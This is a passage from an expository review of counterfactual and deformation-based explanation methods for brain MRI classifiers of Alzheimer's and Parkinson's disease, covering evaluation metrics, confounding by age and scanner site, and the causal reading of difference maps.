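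However, the separation depends on statistical association with the diagnosis rather than on disease itself. The follow-up study, *ICAM-reg* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2021), used ADNI data in which AD patients had an average age of 75.0 and people with MCI 72.3. Age therefore slightly helps the discriminator predict the diagnosis. The encoder can prevent this only by removing signs of age from the content code, which leaves the attribute code to represent them along with the signs of disease.

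The 2021 study also tested whether altered scans would be classified as belonging to the intended group. Using scans of mostly healthy people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, each method redrew scans of people in their seventies to look like those of people aged 45 to 60. A separately trained classifier labelled 94% of real younger scans as young. It gave the same label to 82% of the scans redrawn by ICAM, but only 12% of those redrawn by VA-GAN. Bass and colleagues observed that VA-GAN changed the brightness of voxels but hardly altered the shape of structures.

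This result undercuts VA-GAN's claim to capture every difference between the groups, because 88% of its generated scans still looked old. However, the result concerns ageing rather than Alzheimer's, and the separate classifier had the same architecture as ICAM's attribute encoder, which may have favoured ICAM.

ICAM-reg adds a layer that predicts a number, such as age or a score on the mini-mental state examination, so that maps can follow a continuous scale. Its predictions of the examination score were off by 2.82 points on average, in a test group whose scores had a standard deviation of 3.64. If the scores were normally distributed, predicting the average score for everyone would produce an error of about 0.8 × 3.64 ≈ 2.9 points. The network had therefore learned very little about how impaired each person was, and its maps are weak evidence of severity.

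The age predictions were much better, with an average error of 2.2 years. Among the older people, the average strength of a person's map correlated at 0.31 with the age the network predicted and 0.26 with the person's true age. Bass and colleagues take this to mean that predicted age better reflects the age-related features in the scan. The small difference is equally consistent with the maps partly depicting the network's prediction.

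### Redrawing patients with diffusion models

Most recent generators are diffusion models. In training, software adds noise to real scans and a network learns to remove it in small steps, with a label such as the diagnosis as an extra input. One way to redraw an existing scan is to add some noise and then remove it using a different label. Adding more noise makes it easier to change the diagnosis the scan shows, but also erases more of the person's own anatomy from the image.

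Dhinagar, Thomopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual MRI Generation with Denoising Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on three-dimensional scans labelled with the clinical diagnosis. They then redrew a patient's scan as that of a healthy person of the same age and sex, and used the difference between the two scans as a personal map of the disease. This comparison is closer to the ideal than VA-GAN's because the reference is a healthy brain and the stated aim is to hold age constant.

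Holding age constant matters because ageing alone produces a similar map. In *Cycle Diffusion Model for Counterfactual Image Generation*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model only on scans of people from studies' control groups, then used it to generate versions of a 79-year-old woman's scan at ages 19, 49, 69 and 89. Her ventricles were wider and her cortex thinner at 89, while at the younger ages her ventricles were narrower and her cortex thicker. A reader who did not know that the model had changed her age could easily mistake the map for age 89 for a map of early Alzheimer's.

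In the same study, a separate network estimated the ages of the redrawn scans. Its estimates differed from the intended age by 7.9 years on average, compared with 2.2 years from the true age for real scans. Many of the redrawn scans involved changes of 30 or 60 years, so a model may control age more precisely when it only has to keep it constant. Still, any error in age would appear in the map as an effect of the disease.

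Diffusion models can also change anatomy they should leave alone. Sun and colleagues compared several three-dimensional generators on ADNI scans, using criteria such as realism, reversibility and how small the changes were. Models given anatomical information as input altered the intended regions but did not fully preserve the others. In a difference map, those unintended changes would look like effects of the disease.

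Other recent work uses diffusion to make extra training data. Dhinagar, Thomopoulos and Thompson (2025), in *Generative AI improves MRI-based Detection of Alzheimer's Disease*, trained such a model on 4,098 ADNI scans. *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Brain MRI in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) generates two-dimensional slices from a model trained on only 295 people. A synthetic training scan has to look like a typical AD brain but need not match any particular person, so success at this task is weak evidence that a model can draw one patient's healthy brain.

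### The regions that Oh and colleagues found

Oh and colleagues compared their AD-effect map with a conventional map in both ADNI and the Gwangju cohort (GARD). They made the conventional map by running a *t*-test at every voxel between the real scans of each pair of groups and keeping voxels with *p* < 0.01.

Twenty atlas regions appeared in both kinds of map, in every comparison and in both cohorts. They include the hippocampus and the superior, middle and inferior temporal gyri on both sides, along with parts of the frontal and parietal cortex and the right insula. For these regions, the counterfactual method reproduces what standard statistics already show.

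The AD-effect map also highlighted regions that the *t*-test did not, which Oh and colleagues call "potential biomarkers". The most consistent is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobe. Its left side appeared in every ADNI comparison and two of the four GARD comparisons, and its right side in two comparisons in each cohort. The precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, appeared on the right in ADNI and on the left in GARD. The study cites an earlier report of precuneus shrinkage in early-onset Alzheimer's, so this region is not a new discovery.

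Agreement between an American and a Korean cohort is the best evidence for these regions. Agreement between comparisons is weaker evidence, because Oh and colleagues built the three-way map from the same scans as the pairwise maps. Several of the extra regions appeared in both the CN-against-MCI map and the three-way map, but a chance finding in the first could carry over to the second.

Oh and colleagues suggest that the *t*-test missed these regions because the sample was limited, and that the synthetic scans made up for this. But the generator learned from the same sample, so the synthetic scans do not add new people. The sample is also not small for this purpose. With 433 people with normal cognition and 748 with MCI, a *t*-test at *p* < 0.01 has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. A region that it misses probably differs very little between the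 groups on average.

If the redrawn scans matched the real ones as well as Oh and colleagues believe, the signed average of the difference maps would also equal the difference between the group averages, which is what the *t*-test examines. The extra regions must then come from something else, such as the absolute values, the percentile cut-off or errors in the redrawn scans.

### LiCoL and the test by prediction

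As further support, Oh and colleagues show that their regions are useful for diagnosis by using them as input to LiCoL, a classifier with only 1,536 adjustable parameters. On ADNI it reached an AUC of 0.937 for CN against AD, about the same as the 0.934 of the best large network they tested, which had 29 million parameters. On GARD it reached 0.930. With regions chosen by *t*-test instead, LiCoL scored 0.891 on ADNI.

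They then retrained it on different combinations of regions. These are the AUCs on ADNI:

| Regions given to LiCoL | CN vs AD | CN vs MCI |
|---|---|---|
| All AD-effect regions | 0.937 | 0.768 |
| AD-effect regions that the *t*-test also chose | 0.937 | 0.748 |
| All *t*-test regions | 0.891 | 0.722 |
| *t*-test regions that the AD-effect map also chose | 0.893 | 0.728 |
| All *t*-test regions plus the extra AD-effect ones | 0.915 | 0.739 |

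The second and fourth rows use the same list of regions, yet their scores for CN against AD are 0.937 and 0.893, so the choice of regions cannot explain the advantage. The rows differ in which voxels the map selects within each region and in the region's score on that map, which LiCoL takes as a second input.

The evidence on the proposed biomarkers is mixed. Leaving them out made no difference for CN against AD and lowered the AUC slightly for CN against MCI. Adding them to the *t*-test regions helped in both cases. Most of these differences are small compared with the standard deviations between test runs, which were 0.01 to 0.03.

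LiCoL also gives each region an "AD-relatedness index", which Oh and colleagues read as that region's contribution to a person's diagnosis. Let *q*ᵢ be the map score of region *i*, which is the same for everyone, and *s*ⱼ the person's grey matter in region *j*. In the published formula, the index is proportional to

Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*c* *q*ᵢ *s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*c* *q*ᵢ *s*ₖ)

and *c* is a learned constant. The sum runs over all regions, so the index for the hippocampus is a weighted average of grey matter across the selected regions. It does not isolate the person's hippocampus. The weights also depend on the person's own values, so although Oh and colleagues describe LiCoL as linear, it is linear only once those weights are fixed.

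High accuracy on ADNI does not single out these regions either. *An interpretable machine learning framework with data-informed imaging biomarkers* (2026) reports that a different interpretable model separated AD from controls on ADNI with an AUC of 0.969. The model's AUC was 0.871 on an outside cohort, but the task there was harder because the comparison group had noticed a decline in their own memory.

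### Accuracy gains in LEAR

*Learn-Explain-Reinforce* uses the maps to improve the classifier. For each training scan, its generator makes one map towards CN and one towards AD. Adding their absolute values gives a guidance map. New attention layers in the classifier then strengthen or weaken its features at each location, and a penalty trains them to emphasise the places the guidance map marks. The classifier's original weights stay fixed.

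Three-class accuracy on 1,538 ADNI scans rose from 58.0% to 63.5% after one round of this training and to 67.2% after a second, but a third round brought no further gain. The total gain is about 140 more correct diagnoses. Accuracy also rose for every pair of groups.

The maps may account for only part of the gain in accuracy. When the researchers simply added the redrawn scans to the training data, accuracy reached only 58.8%. They also attribute an improvement of about 11% to redesigning the attention layers. If that is a relative figure, the older design would have reached roughly 60.5%, so most of the gain depended on the redesign. Training the same layers with a scrambled guidance map would show how much the counterfactuals contribute.

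The model in *An Interpretable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis Model via Gray Matter Attention-Guided Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) uses attention to grey matter to guide the counterfactuals, whereas LEAR uses counterfactual maps to guide its attention layers.

### Why useful regions need not be damaged regions

Even a clear gain in accuracy would not show that the disease affects a region. Suppose the hippocampus measures 4.4 cubic centimetres in people with large brains and 3.6 in people with small brains, and Alzheimer's removes 0.6 from either. A patient with a large brain then has 3.8, more than a healthy person with a small brain, so hippocampal volume alone cannot separate the groups.

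The classifier could also use a region that the disease never affects and that measures 44 cubic centimetres in large brains and 36 in small ones. Hippocampal volume minus a tenth of this region's volume is 0 in every healthy person and −0.6 in every patient. The unaffected region makes the diagnosis perfect because it indicates how large the hippocampus would be without the disease. Scaling brains to a template removes much of the variation in overall size, but variation in age and scan quality can also make an unaffected region useful for diagnosis.

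This region could appear on a counterfactual difference map. The classifier's score moves towards AD if the hippocampus shrinks, but also if the untouched region grows, so a counterfactual generator may enlarge healthy tissue to change the label. A signed map would show the enlargement as a suspicious gain in grey matter. An AD-effect map discards the sign, so the enlargement would look the same as damage.

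Conversely, the disease may damage a region that adds nothing to a classifier's accuracy because the hippocampus already provides the same information. This redundancy led Baumgartner and colleagues to abandon classifiers. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of the extra regions, whether or not they improve it. Repeated scans would be a better test. If the ventromedial prefrontal cortex shrinks faster in people who go on to develop Alzheimer's than in people of the same age who do not, the case for it as a biomarker would be much stronger.

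## The maps as evidence of what the classifier uses

Researchers can test a claim about the classifier in seconds, while testing a claim about what the disease does to a region takes years of repeated scans. If a map is supposed to change a scan's label from normal to AD, a researcher can add it to the scan, run the classifier and check the new label. This test works even if the classifier is wrong about the disease. For example, if a network has learned to treat wide ventricles as a sign of AD at any age, a map that widens the ventricles describes the network correctly, even though it would be a poor guide to who is ill.

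Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, make the strongest case for reading the maps as evidence of what the classifier uses. They argue that an auditor needs an image close to the original that the classifier labels as diseased, whether or not it looks realistic. If a small edit with no medical meaning changes the label, the auditor has found a fault in the classifier. They also object to generators, including LEAR's, because these use one opaque network to explain another. A change in the redrawn scan may come from the classifier's decision rule or from what the generator has learned about typical brains.

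Their alternative needs no generator. For each of many tumour images, software first masks parts of the image to find the smallest set of pixels that the classifier still labels "tumour". To explain a scan that the classifier calls tumour-free, the algorithm finds the most similar tumour image and takes the brightness values of that image's smallest set. It then moves the pixels in a small rectangle of the tumour-free scan towards those values, and enlarges the rectangle if the label does not change. On 560 brain MRI slices, the best version changed 85% of the labels within a tight limit on the size of the change. Two generative methods did worse under the same limit.

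However, Alzheimer's thins tissue across much of the brain, unlike a tumour, which is local, and a rectangle of brightness values taken from reference images cannot imitate that. Removing the generator reduces outside influence on the explanation, but the result still depends on the shape of the rectangle and the choice of reference images.

### Validity, fidelity and proximity

*Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers* (Arudkar, Evans and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for a counterfactual image. Other researchers use similar ones, sometimes under different names.

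Validity means that the classifier gives the altered scan the target label. The usual measure is the conversion rate, the share of scans whose label changes as intended. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, uses the average error between the predicted value and the target when the output is a number, such as age.

The classifier under study decides whether a change is valid, so a high conversion rate does not show that the altered scans resemble disease. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) describes a stricter check called the oracle score, which records whether two independently trained classifiers assign the same new label. A map that fails this check may still correctly show a quirk of one network, so an auditor need not discard it.

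Fidelity means that the altered scan looks like a real one. A common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network trained on other images condenses each scan into a list of features, and the software compares the features of real and altered scans:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two groups, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A score of zero means the groups match in both respects. A tiny change to each scan will barely affect the score, even if the change makes no anatomical sense.

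Proximity means that the counterfactual differs little from the original image. One measure is the average absolute change in brightness per voxel, which is ‖*M*‖₁ from LEAR's size penalty, divided by the number of voxels. This average is hard to interpret alone, so some researchers compare it with the average distance between random pairs of images, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations.

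A model can produce realistic images and reversible edits and still change regions it should leave alone. In the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, one model had by far the best realism score (FID), and its edits could be reversed almost perfectly. Yet with every model tested, the volumes of the frontal lobe, cingulate cortex, occipital lobe and insula were less accurate when these regions should have stayed the same than when they were the intended target of the edit.

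### Changes that mean nothing to an anatomist

A change can meet all three requirements and still have no anatomical meaning. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows that one optimisation problem can produce both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial attack. For a classifier *f* and target label *t*, it looks for the *x*′ that minimises

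*d*(*x*, *x*′) + λ *d*′(*f*(*x*′), *t*)

The search for a counterfactual image minimizes its distance from the original image and the distance of the classifier's output from the desired output, with λ setting the balance between them. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) call counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent and argue that they differ in whether the change means something to a person.

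Freiesleben proposes two formal differences between adversarial examples and counterfactuals. An adversarial example must be misclassified, and it need not be the closest image that changes the output, whereas a counterfactual should be the closest. Misclassification is hard to test for a redrawn scan because the scan belongs to no real patient and so has no true diagnosis. An anatomist can only judge whether the scan now shows signs of the disease.

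Adversarial changes can be tiny because a classifier adds up evidence from many voxels. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of a million voxel values, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001, shifting each value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. Shifting the values in random directions typically moves the score by only √1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.01, because most of the contributions cancel.

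Real networks can behave much like simple sums. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* reports that, on three-dimensional scans of brain tumours, noise designed to alter the classifier's predictions changed 7% of them at the lowest of three strengths and 74% at the highest. Random noise of the same size changed none.

Kelly and colleagues would count a map of such noise as a legitimate finding, and it does expose a weakness in the classifier. But it may reveal little about how the classifier diagnoses patients, because the pattern may not occur in any patient's scan. An auditor who wants to know how a classifier treats real patients therefore has good reason to ask for realistic changes. Still, it is not always easy to tell such noise from a pattern the classifier uses in diagnosis. Freiesleben cites work by Ilyas and colleagues that traces adversarial examples to patterns in the training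 data that predict the label but that people do not use.

One way to exclude noise is to let the method move tissue but not repaint it. A deformation fills each point *p* of the new scan with the brightness found at a nearby point of the old one:

*x*′(*p*) = *x*(*p* + *u*(*p*))

If the displacement *u* varies smoothly, neighbouring points move together. If the deformation is also invertible, tissue cannot fold over itself, and the Jacobian determinant (the local volume ratio) is positive everywhere. An anatomist can describe any such change as a shift, expansion or contraction.

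This restriction limits adversarial changes but doesn't rule them out. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) used small deformations to attack two networks that classify photographs. The attacks succeeded on about 99% of the images the networks had classified correctly, and the largest pixel displacement in each image averaged only about 0.6 of a pixel. In the paper's example of a smoother deformation, the deformation had to be larger to work, which suggests that stiffer constraints give more protection.

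### DBCE

The DBCE method of Peters and colleagues searches for a deformation separately for each scan, so it needs no trained generator. It lays a coarse grid of control points over the brain and moves each voxel by a weighted average of the displacements of the 64 control points around it. The classifier *f* gives a number between −1 and 1, and its sign is the diagnosis. The algorithm adjusts the control points step by step to lower

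sign(*f*(*x*)) *f*(*x*′) + λ₁*R*₁ + λ₂*R*₂ + λ₃*R*₃

The first term falls as the output moves towards the other diagnosis. *R*₁ penalises neighbouring control points that move so differently that tissue might fold, *R*₂ penalises total movement, and *R*₃ penalises movement outside the brain. The search stops as soon as the diagnosis changes, which takes about 33 steps and 8 seconds.

Peters and colleagues applied DBCE to a small convolutional network they had trained on 776 ADNI scans. They averaged the absolute differences between original and deformed scans over 235 patients. The average map highlighted the temporal lobes and ventricles but not the frontal, parietal or occipital areas.

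The ventricles may stand out partly because they have sharp edges. For small movements, the change in brightness at a voxel is roughly the displacement times the brightness slope there. Moving a border by half a voxel changes the brightness by 30 where it rises from 20 to 80 over one voxel, but only by 10 where it rises from 60 to 80. The search is also biased towards edges, as Alaifari and colleagues point out for their own algorithm, because moving tissue of uniform brightness has no effect on the image. A map of the volume ratio would remove the effect of the brightness slope on the displayed values, but not the bias in the search.

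To test whether the maps were repeatable, Peters and colleagues trained the same network four times from different random starting weights. The resulting maps had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with less reassuring results, in which Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues restored grey matter in patients' density maps until an Alzheimer's classifier classed them as healthy. The areas that needed restoring differed each time they retrained the network, although its accuracy did not change.

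High repeatability could mean that the four networks learned the same features, or that DBCE's penalties and bias toward edges produce similar maps even for networks that learned different ones. Running DBCE on a network trained with shuffled diagnoses would help distinguish these explanations. If the map still highlighted the temporal lobes, it could not be showing what the network had learned about Alzheimer's.

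### A planted disease

Arudkar and colleagues also use deformations, but they train a generator to produce them from a scan and a target label. A series of U-Nets predicts a velocity for every voxel, first at low resolution and then in finer detail. To turn the velocities into a deformation, the software scales them down until the movement is too small to fold tissue. It then applies this small deformation to itself repeatedly, doubling the number of steps each time. The full deformation is invertible because each small step is.

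The training losses resemble LEAR's but are adapted for deformations. The discriminator scores 64 patches separately rather than the whole scan at once, which makes local errors easier to detect. Other loss terms penalise long movements, abrupt differences between neighbouring movements, and any change that remains visible after both scans are blurred. DBCE stops once the label changes, but here the classification loss keeps falling as the classifier's confidence in the new label rises, so the generator tends to change the scan more than is needed to change the label.

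Arudkar and colleagues tested the maps on a simulated disease, so they knew which regions the maps should highlight. They randomly assigned people to a healthy or a diseased group so that age and scanner would not differ systematically between the groups. They then warped each scan in the diseased group at one of two fixed locations, either shrinking white matter in the cerebellum or deforming the right ventricle. A classifier trained on these scans was 99.8% accurate.

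The generator changed the classifier's label for almost every test scan. The average map showed both planted deformations when the generator turned diseased scans into healthy ones, but only one of them when it turned healthy scans into diseased ones. Integrated gradients, the heatmap method used for comparison, also highlighted regions where nothing had been planted.

The match between the maps and the planted deformations is better evidence than most explanation methods can offer, because the true difference between the groups is known. However, Arudkar and colleagues judged the match by eye. A numerical comparison would show whether the maps recovered the deformations' size and extent as well as their location. The test is also easier than mapping Alzheimer's, whose effects have no fixed location and overlap with those of ageing.

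When the researchers then applied the average deformation to every scan, it turned 89% of healthy scans into diseased ones but only 38% of diseased scans into healthy ones. The lower figure would make sense if half the patients need a correction to the cerebellum and the other half need one to the ventricle. The average contains each correction at half strength, so a patient with a deformed ventricle gets half the necessary correction and an unnecessary change to the cerebellum. An average map can therefore show every feature of a disease but fit few of the patients.

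### The Parkinson's classifier

The second test used a real disease, Parkinson's, and a classifier with 77.9% accuracy. The deformations changed the classifier's output for every test scan, while a comparison generator that could alter brightness freely changed it for at least 98.5% of them. Even the average deformation made the classifier label all the healthy scans as Parkinson's and 95% of the Parkinson's scans as healthy.

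The free edits changed brightness by about 0.0006 on average, about 15 times less than the deformations, which changed it by about 0.01. Two random people's scans, after registration to a template, differed by 0.02. The gap between the edits and the deformations would be expected if the free edits exploited the classifier's sensitivity to faint patterns, but deformations also change brightness considerably when they move a high-contrast border. The figures need checking because the study gives a change of 0.0092 for the average of the free edits, and averaging should not make edits 14 times larger.

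The study's results and discussion are also inconsistent about the direction of the brainstem change. In the results, the brainstem and ventricles expand when a healthy scan is changed into a Parkinson's scan, and contract in the reverse case. The discussion describes the brainstem change as atrophy and counts it as agreement with a known sign of Parkinson's. Confusion over the direction of the deformation could explain the discrepancy, since software that fills each voxel in the new image from a position in the old one can produce a volume ratio above 1 where a structure shrinks. But reversing the direction would make the ventricles shrink too, whereas loss of brain tissue normally widens them.

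For an auditor, an enlarged brainstem is not necessarily an error, because the classifier may associate it with the label "Parkinson's" for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as differences between the studies the scans came from. All 459 patients came from the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI), but only 142 of the 830 controls did. The rest came from ADNI and OASIS-1.

| Source | Share of training participants | Share of test participants |
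|---|---|---|
| PPMI, patients | 50% | 50% |
| PPMI, controls | 8% | 27% |
| ADNI, controls | 19% | 3% |
| OASIS-1, controls | 21% | 18% |

A classifier that recognised PPMI scans and labelled them all as Parkinson's would be right for about 92% of the training participants and 72% of the test participants. The real classifier's accuracy is not much higher than 72%, though it seems to be calculated over scans rather than participants. Arudkar and colleagues matched patients and controls by age and sex, but this does not prevent a classifier from relying on where the scans came from.

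Networks can learn to identify the site where a scan was made. *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* (Souza, Wilms and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,880 scans of Parkinson's patients and healthy people from 41 sites. The networks identified the site with 85% accuracy, and matching the scans' brightness to a common reference did not lower it. Networks given only maps of local volume still reached 54%. Brain shape therefore carries information about the site, partly because the sites scanned different kinds of people.

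A disease classifier can pick up this information without being trained to. In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues froze a Parkinson's classifier and retrained only its last layer. Using features learned for diagnosis, the new layer identified the site with 71% accuracy and the scanner with 79%, compared with 74% for the diagnosis itself. They attributed about half of the link between true and predicted diagnosis to the site. Arudkar and colleagues' classifier might also have learned to recognise the study a scan came from. Their conversion rates cannot rule this out, because a generator could then change the classifier's output just as reliably by making scans from one study resemble those from another. Repeating the analysis with patients and controls from PPMI alone would be a fairer test.

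### The smallest change and the full extent of the disease

A small change is easier to interpret, but it may leave out much of what the disease does. Let *h* be the shrinkage of the hippocampus and *c* the shrinkage of the temporal cortex, in units where a typical patient has lost 1 of each. Suppose a classifier diagnoses AD when

2*h* + *c* ≥ 2

A healthy person starts with *h* = *c* = 0. If the penalty is the sum of the changes, the change that reaches the diagnosis with the lowest penalty is *h* = 1 and *c* = 0, so the map leaves the temporal cortex blank. If the penalty is the square root of the sum of squares, that change is *h* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.4, so the map shows less than half of the typical patient's cortical loss. Both maps are correct about the classifier, but neither shows the typical patient, who has *h* = *c* = 1.

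The smallest change can also leave out features that the classifier uses. In this example, the classifier uses the temporal cortex, but the first map omits it. This happened with the planted disease, where the classifier could recognise both deformations but the map from healthy to diseased showed only one.

Kelly and colleagues distinguish sufficient explanations from complete ones. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classifier's label when all other pixels are masked. A complete explanation must also be necessary, so masking only those pixels changes the label. Complete explanations are generally larger, and in the team's tests they led to better counterfactuals at small distances. But a complete explanation covers only what decides one label, so it is not guaranteed to give a full account of the disease.

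Arudkar and colleagues ran similar tests on their Parkinson's deformations, after dividing the brain into five regions. Keeping only the changes in the region that contains the midbrain was enough to convert 93% of healthy scans and 99% of Parkinson's scans. But removing the changes from any single region, including that one, prevented conversion in at most 4% of scans. The generator had therefore changed more than conversion required, and evidence from several regions could substitute for the midbrain, neither of which the average map alone would have shown.

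When Peters and colleagues used DBCE to deform one anatomical structure at a time, the classifier's diagnosis rarely changed from healthy to AD. They infer that their classifier combines evidence from separate parts of the brain. The contrast with the midbrain result may also reflect the methods, because Arudkar and colleagues used much larger regions and a generator that changes the image more than is needed to change the label.

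VA-GAN is designed to produce fuller maps, but these can include changes that the classifier ignores. LEAR's losses balance a small change against a full one. Researchers could instead keep each change small and generate several different ones for the same scan, which would show more than one way to reach the same diagnosis. *Unifying VXAI* describes measuring the variety of such a set by the average distance between its members.

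### Cues that a deformation cannot change

Restricting the search to deformations also leaves out some possible changes, because moving tissue cannot change the typical brightness of grey matter or add a new lesion. This matters even for diseases that alter the brain's shape, because the classifier may not rely on shape. For example, a classifier might add one point for a small hippocampus and three for the brightness typical of a certain scanner, and call a scan diseased at two points or more. In real patients, brightness would decide the diagnosis. A deformation could still reach two points by making the hippocampus far smaller than any patient's, and the map would then make the classifier look like a detector of hippocampal atrophy. A high conversion rate shows that shape can change the output, but not that shape normally determines it.

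Grey-matter difference maps also miss some image changes. Oh and colleagues' generator can change brightness, but their conversion to grey-matter density discards any change that does not affect the segmentation or the registration. An auditor should therefore also examine the raw map *M*, which would still contain those changes.

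## When a difference map can be read as a causal effect

A difference map can describe a classifier correctly without any assumptions about what causes what, but interpreting it as the effect of a disease requires several. Oh and colleagues interpret their maps this way when they call the average map an estimate of the "average causal disease effect".

The phrase comes from research on treatments. For one place in the brain, let *Y*(1) be the grey matter a person would have there with Alzheimer's, and *Y*(0) the grey matter the same person would have without it. The effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). The average causal effect is the mean of these differences over a population:

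ACE = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)]

Nobody can scan the same person both with and without the disease at the same age. Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues (2022), in *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine*, describe this as the fundamental problem of causal inference. What researchers can observe is the difference between two groups,

E[*Y* | *D* = 1] − E[*Y* | *D* = 0]

where *D* is 1 for people who have the disease and 0 for people who do not. The two formulas agree if chance alone decides who falls ill, as it decides who gets the drug in a randomised trial. Alzheimer's does not strike at random, so the group difference equals the causal effect only under further assumptions.

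A difference map uses a generated scan in place of the missing one, but the generated scan can inherit any bias in the comparison between groups. Oh and colleagues' map also averages the absolute values of the differences, whereas the average causal effect (ACE) keeps their signs.

### What the causal reading assumes

The comparison must account for every confounder, such as age. A variant of the apolipoprotein E gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's, but it is a confounder only if it also affects the brain by some route other than the disease. Otherwise, it can be left out.

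The groups must also overlap, meaning that people of every age, sex and genotype in the study could be in either group. Where they don't overlap, the generator has to extrapolate. In the Gwangju cohort, 130 people aged 60 to 70 had MCI and only 19 had AD, so a map showing how a 65-year-old's MCI scan would differ with AD rests on very few AD patients of about that age.

Sanchez and colleagues also require consistency, meaning that the treatment must be unambiguously defined. A drug at a fixed dose meets this requirement, but Alzheimer's does not. A person's brain would look different after one year of the disease than after ten, so there is no single answer to what it would look like "with Alzheimer's". At best, the map shows the stage typical of the patients in the training data.

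Next, the disease must cause the brain's appearance and not the reverse. Sanchez and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for the disease itself, since shrinkage is one of its symptoms. But they note that clinicians use all available information, including images, to make the diagnosis. Suppose two people have the same memory trouble, and a doctor diagnoses Alzheimer's only in the one whose hippocampus looks small. If that hippocampus was always small, the group difference partly reflects natural variation rather than disease. The labels in ADNI and Gwangju follow criteria based largely on memory and daily functioning, which should limit this problem.

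Finally, the generator must change what the disease changes and nothing else. Any blurred edge or registration error that remains after averaging would be mistaken for an effect of Alzheimer's.

Oh and colleagues concede part of this in their conclusion, where they write that counterfactual reasoning about causes has to consider "various confounders such as age, gender, or genetic factors". They leave a model that does so to future work, so for now the term "average causal disease effect" describes what they hope to estimate.

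They did test, in one experiment, whether redrawn scans make a classifier less dependent on age. They trained LiCoL to separate MCI from AD, with and without the redrawn scans, and measured its precision (the share of positive results that are correct) in each age band. Precision rose in every band of both cohorts, with the largest gain among people aged 80 to 90 in Gwangju, from 57% to 77%. However, the generator had changed the diagnosis in these scans, not the age, and the researchers did not check whether the redrawn brains still looked as old as the originals. Extra training data can improve a classifier even if the redrawing also changed how old the brains looked.

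### How age inflates the effect

Suppose that grey-matter density in the hippocampus follows this rule:

density = 0.70 − 0.004 × (age − 70) − 0.06*D* + *U*

Each year of age lowers hippocampal density by 0.004, and the disease lowers it by 0.06. *U* stands for everything else that affects hippocampal density, and it averages zero in both groups. The patients average 78 years old and the controls 70.

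The average density is 0.70 in the controls and 0.70 − 0.032 − 0.06 = 0.608 in the patients. Of this 0.092 difference, 0.06 comes from the disease and 0.032 from the eight-year difference in age. A generator that reproduces the whole group difference therefore overstates the effect of the disease by about half.

An eight-year age gap is wide, but real cohorts have age gaps too. In the Gwangju cohort, the AD group is 4.7 years older than the CN group, which would add 0.019 to the 0.06 at the same rate of ageing.

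VA-GAN is designed to reproduce the whole group difference, including the effects of ageing. In the method of Oh and colleagues, if signs of ageing raise the classifier's score for AD, the generator can reach the target label partly by making the brain look older.

There is evidence that classifiers respond to age in this way. Sanchez and colleagues report that a convolutional network diagnosing AD from ADNI scans had a precision of 91% for people in their seventies but 76% for those aged 80 to 90, so about one in four of its AD diagnoses in the older group was wrong. They attribute the lower precision to healthy old brains that resemble diseased ones. When they retrained the network with scans that another generator had redrawn at different ages while keeping the diagnosis fixed, precision in the oldest group rose to 84%.

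They also used a generator to produce two series of images from the scan of a healthy 64-year-old. In one series, they kept the person healthy and raised the age to 73 in three-year steps. In the other, they kept the age at 64 and changed the diagnosis to MCI and then AD. The difference images from the two series looked alike.

### Three steps to a counterfactual

A structural causal model (SCM) has one equation for each variable, describing how that variable's direct causes produce it. Munroe and colleagues note that every such model has a graph that shows the researchers' assumptions about how the data arose. In the hippocampal example, the graph has arrows from age to both disease and density, and from disease to density. *U* is an exogenous variable, meaning that it affects the outcome but its causes are not part of the model.

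*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) describes the standard procedure for computing a counterfactual from these equations. An example is a healthy control aged 72 with a density of 0.712.

1. Abduction works out what is particular to this person. At 72 and without the disease, the rule predicts 0.70 − 0.008 = 0.692. The observed density is 0.712, so *U* = 0.02.
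2. Action sets *D* to 1 and removes the arrow from age to disease. The person now has Alzheimer's because the researcher says so, and everything that the disease does not affect stays the same, including the age of 72.
3. Prediction runs the equations again with the same *U*. The result is 0.692 − 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.652.

The difference is −0.06, the true effect of the disease in this example. A generator that subtracts the whole group gap instead gives 0.712 − 0.092 = 0.620, so the hippocampus looks eight years too old as well as diseased.

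Abduction makes the answer specific to the individual. Without it, the model could only predict the density of an average 72-year-old with Alzheimer's, which is 0.632. The control had a denser hippocampus than most people of that age, and abduction carries this difference over to the counterfactual.

### Whether causal language needs a causal model

Pawlowski and colleagues distinguish their models from most methods for altering images. Translating an image from one style to another, or explaining a network's output, raises questions that sound counterfactual, but they write that these methods "do not explicitly model associations, interventions, nor causal structure". On that view, a map from LEAR or VA-GAN shows how to edit a scan, and it is a mistake to call the edit an effect of the disease.

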